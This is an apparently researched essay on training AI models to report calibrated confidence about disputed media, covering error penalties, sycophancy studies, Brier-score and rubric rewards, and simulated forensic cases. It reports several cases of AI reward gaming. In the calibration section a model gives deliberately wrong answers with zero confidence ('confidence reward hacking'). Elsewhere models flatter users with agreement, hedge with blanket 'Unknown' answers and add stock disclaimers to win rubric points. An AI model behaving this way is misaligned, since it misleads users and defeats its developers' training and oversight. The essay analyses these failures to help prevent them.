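| Chance of being right | No penalty | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In February 2026 the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score the answers. When an error lost them 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These models are no longer the newest, but the results suggest that stating the penalty isn't enough and that a model needs training to respond to it.

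Penalties for errors also solve only part of the problem with disputed media. A model trained on "Is this recording real?" might learn to answer "I don't know" about the Manipur tapes and leave out the cuts that both sides accept. Scoring each issue separately, as in the proposed test, would help, but the scheme would still have no score for an answer like "the findings point towards him, weakly". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer.

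Some invented details originate before any of this grading, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even when the training text contains none. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at that stage. The date of a laboratory's report on an obscure clip is also the kind of fact that appears only once, so it is better to train an assistant to look it up than to remember it.

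### Why models learn to agree

Developers also train assistants on people's ratings of their answers. If raters like answers that agree with them, the training will encourage the assistant to agree with users whether or not they are right. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews how researchers have measured models' tendency to agree with users. Work from 2023 found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. A 2026 study of advice about personal relationships found that AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. According to *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), models defer more to statements than to questions, and still more when the user writes in the first person. A model is therefore more likely to agree that a video is fake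 if the user writes "I'm sure this video is fake" than if the user asks whether it is.

These studies measure finished models, so they don't show how much of the agreement comes from training on approval ratings. But developers treat the agreement as a training problem. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites documentation of OpenAI's decision to withdraw a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, and of a later training reward aimed at sycophancy.

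Training for disputed media could use paired conversations like those in the proposed test, and reward the model for changing its answer only when the user supplies the raw file. Simply penalizing agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* avoids this by labelling each user's claim for whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is.

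### Written principles and example answers

The simplest method is to write down what a good answer does and show the model examples. In the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Later, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

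For forensic disputes, a principle might be "Say which question each examiner answered". People who understand forensic reports would have to write or check perhaps a few hundred example answers. They wouldn't need to know whether each clip was authentic, which is an advantage because few disputes get settled.

Showing a model examples first can make its answers less accurate, though. In one mathematics experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed a model 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, then trained it with rewards. Its confidence became more accurate than that of a model trained only with rewards. But on other subjects it got 43.8 per cent of the answers right, compared with 50.9 per cent for the rewards-only model. The researchers suspect that the model shown the examples lost some of its earlier knowledge.

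Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which training on new facts reduced invented answers at first and later increased them. The training examples should therefore include the forensic reports in the prompt, so that the model learns to use them rather than to produce confident details about laboratories.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual score for a factual question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing. Damani and colleagues had their model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and used this reward:

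reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the squared part is the Brier score. A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it reports 60 per cent confidence, 0.27 if it reports 90 per cent and 0.20 if it reports 100 per cent. When the reported confidence matches the model's chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so choosing the most likely answer also increases the reward.

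Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs of text. They left both paragraphs in for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. The model had to judge whether it had enough evidence, much as an assistant must when it finds only one of two laboratory reports. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model generate several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

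| Training | Right answers, same task | Calibration error, same task | Right answers, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The combined reward almost removed this gap on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other tests the gap was still 21 percentage points, and the researchers say that such errors often remain high. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap on the training task just from 37 to 34 percentage points.

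The two parts of the reward have to be in the right proportion. With the Brier part alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right would average −0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on ordinary datasets. They also prove which rewards prevent it. Even doubling the weight of the Brier part would reward deliberate errors, because an honest answer with a 40 per cent chance of being right would then average −0.08, while a deliberate error with zero confidence would still score 0.

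The model can't use this trick on a yes-or-no question such as "Has somebody edited the clip?" if it only has to state a probability, because it gives no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose. The Brier score therefore works by itself. This suits disputed media, since most disputes break down into yes-or-no questions.

GRPO normally divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that this shifts the probabilities a model reports and makes its forecasts worse, while accuracy hardly changes, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another method, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict.

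### Training on news forecasts

Forecasting, like assessing a forensic dispute, requires a model to weigh incomplete reports before the outcome is known. Far more forecasts than forensic disputes are eventually settled, so forecasting provides more examples for training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with known answers. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On later events, it had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Its confidence also became more accurate on general tests of facts and science.

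One of their results shows how a reward can lead to blanket hedging. When they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. In theory, an honest guess still scores higher, but a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right averages only 0.01, compared with 0 for "Unknown", so the reward did little to encourage guessing. Adding another point for each right answer raised that average to 0.11. "Unknown" then fell to about 4 per cent of answers, and forecasts improved.

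That fix would be dangerous for questions about who appears in a clip. The extra point would reward the model for naming someone when the name has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the person might be a private citizen. Training questions about identity should cover only whether an already public claim is right.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a forecasting model to search for evidence, using only about 2,100 questions. Its calibration error fell by 30 to 40 per cent, and it finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. The gains came mostly from 104 questions to which a prediction market had given a probability between 30 and 70 per cent. On easier questions, every competent model found the answer. Disputed media are more like the uncertain questions, so the result is encouraging, though the sample is small.

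### Training on conflicting evidence

An experiment that tested models on biology results is closer to the task of reading several expert reports. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a certain gene's activity, and up to 16 results from related experiments. Some results were closely relevant and others hardly relevant. The model had to state the probability that a direct test, which it didn't see, supported the hypothesis.

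Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could often tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones. But the probabilities they gave were too low on average, and their Brier scores were not reliably better than they would have been if the models had answered 50 per cent every time. The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to single results, and the order of the results affected their answers. Training an open model, Qwen3-30B, with a Brier reward corrected most of the error in its probabilities and made it better at ranking hypotheses.

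The most useful finding for disputed media is that training transferred only partly to a new subject area. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 26 and 70 per cent of the performance of a version trained on all three. Its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it had lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Similarly, a model trained on disputed photographs might avoid exaggeration when assessing cloned voices but be poor at judging which findings about a voice deserve trust.

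### Training the prose

These methods score a stated number, but most answers about disputed media contain none. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring what a reader learns from the text instead. It defines a model's writing as calibrated if people who rely on that writing can make calibrated predictions.

Their training of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had two stages.

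1. The model wrote many paragraphs in reply to the same request. A second model summarised them, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. The first model then learned to write such summaries directly.
2. The model wrote a new paragraph. A simulated reader used it to answer a related question by giving a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right one.

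The model became much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and was about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and to biographies, which were not part of its training.

This method deals directly with false balance because it scores the impression an answer leaves. In the invented example of the minister taking an envelope, the evidence justified about 95 per cent confidence that the video was authentic. The table shows the reward for three impressions. The last column gives the average reward over many cases with evidence of that strength.

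| Reader's probability that the video is authentic | If authentic | If fake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, after reading "Forensic experts are divided" | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 95%, after a well-judged answer | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.20 |
| 99%, after an overconfident answer | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.24 |

The well-judged answer scores best, and false balance scores far worse than mild overconfidence. But if the reader became completely certain that the media was authentic, a single fake would bring an infinite penalty.

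The simulated reader is the weak point. Koehler's participants misjudged how far economists agreed even when given the exact figures. A simulated reader that interpreted the figures perfectly would fail to flag an answer that misleads people. Developers would need a few thousand judgments from real people, on answers about many disputes, to make the simulated reader make the same mistakes as people.

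Tan and colleagues describe a later method, from 2026, that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and rewards scores that match the facts. This could help a developer find where an answer goes wrong. But showing users all those scores would be a mistake, given how people responded to word-by-word and step-by-step uncertainty in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

### Grading with a rubric

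An answer can leave the right impression and still omit who paid for a report, or invent a laboratory. A rubric is a list of things that an answer should or should not do, which a language model uses to grade it. The grade then becomes the reward. For the Manipur recordings, a rubric might give a point for each of these:

- saying that the recording has cuts
- saying separately that nobody has settled whose voice it is
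- naming both laboratories and their clients
- explaining why their findings on the voice differ
- giving the date of the latest evidence

It might also deduct three points for each finding that no report contains. A reply that said only "experts disagree" would score 0. An answer that earned all five points but invented one laboratory result would score 2.

Rubrics can grade answers about unsettled disputes, which the Brier score can't. But a rubric's wording can bring back the incentive to guess. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that isn't graded simply right or wrong, uses a ten-point rubric. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may score lower on it than a fair answer containing invented facts.

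A rubric can also teach the model to add stock disclaimers. If a grader gives a point for "mentions limitations", the model can earn it every time by saying that detection tools are imperfect. The grader should give credit only for caveats specific to the case. One check is to show the grader the caveat alongside reports on a different clip, and give no credit if it fits both cases equally well.

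### Where the training cases could come from

Chandak and colleagues used more than 50,000 settled questions. There may not be even the 290 or so settled forensic disputes needed for a good test, and the few that exist would be better kept for testing. That leaves simulated cases for training, which a developer could produce in four steps.

1. Decide whether an imaginary clip is fake, and how likely that was from what is known about its source.
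2. Give each imaginary examiner a copy of the file, a method and an error rate, and decide whether any of them merely repeats another.
3. Draw their findings at random from those error rates, including some "inconclusive" verdicts and refusals.
4. Have language models write the reports, denials and news stories in varied styles, with some misleading headlines.

Because the developer set the error rates, they can calculate the correct probability exactly, as in the earlier example where two conflicting reports led to 52 per cent. They can then reward the model for coming close to that probability, which gives a steadier signal than the truth about a single clip.

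The share of fakes should vary widely across the simulated cases, with clues in the text that let the model estimate it each time. Half of the hypotheses in Igoe's experiment were true, and a model trained on simulated clips with the same split could learn to start from 50 per cent. If a real source's clips are fake only 5 per cent of the time, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of fakery should bring the model's estimate to about 30 per cent, but starting from 50 per cent would bring it to 89 per cent.

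A simulation also contains only what its designer knew. If the simulated examiners catch 95 per cent of cloned voices, the model will learn to give real examiners' findings more weight than the Czech results justify.

Open disputes could add some real cases to the training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model searches for evidence on open questions and is rewarded once the answer is known. But most forensic disputes are never settled, so the model would get no reward for them.

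### Learned deference to official laboratories

A model can score well in training by following a shortcut. Suppose that, in the training cases, government laboratories are right 90 per cent of the time and private ones 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the government laboratory is right 79 per cent of the time, so a model could earn a good reward by always siding with it, without reading either report.

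None of these experiments tested for this habit in forensic disputes, but it is plausible there because most of the models that Schuster and colleagues studied already preferred claims from government agencies. When asked about the Manipur recordings, such a model might present the public university's result, that it could not identify the speaker, as the real answer and dismiss the other finding because it came from a private laboratory.

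Developers could weaken the shortcut by swapping the laboratories' names in half of the simulated cases while leaving the copies, methods and findings unchanged. The names would then carry no information, so the model would have to use the rest of the report. Removing the link completely might go too far, since some official laboratories have better equipment and stricter quality checks. It would be better to state those facts in the report, so the model can learn to weigh them regardless of who runs the laboratory.

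### New kinds of media

Training sets a model's habits at one moment, but generators and forensic methods keep changing. The evidence is mixed on whether good calibration carries over to unfamiliar subjects. Chandak's and Band's models stayed better calibrated on them, while Damani's still had a large error. These experiments tested new subjects but not what happens when evidence that used to be reliable no longer is.

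That second kind of change is more dangerous for disputed media. A model may have correctly learned to give a close voice match 90 per cent confidence. Once convincing clones become common, that figure is too high, but nothing in the model's training would make it lower its confidence.

Developers can check for overconfidence before release by leaving one medium or generator out of the training data and testing the model on it, as Igoe and colleagues did with areas of biology. If the model is overconfident there, they could train it to look for each method's error rate on recent files, and to report when nobody has measured it, so that it has less to unlearn when a new generator appears.
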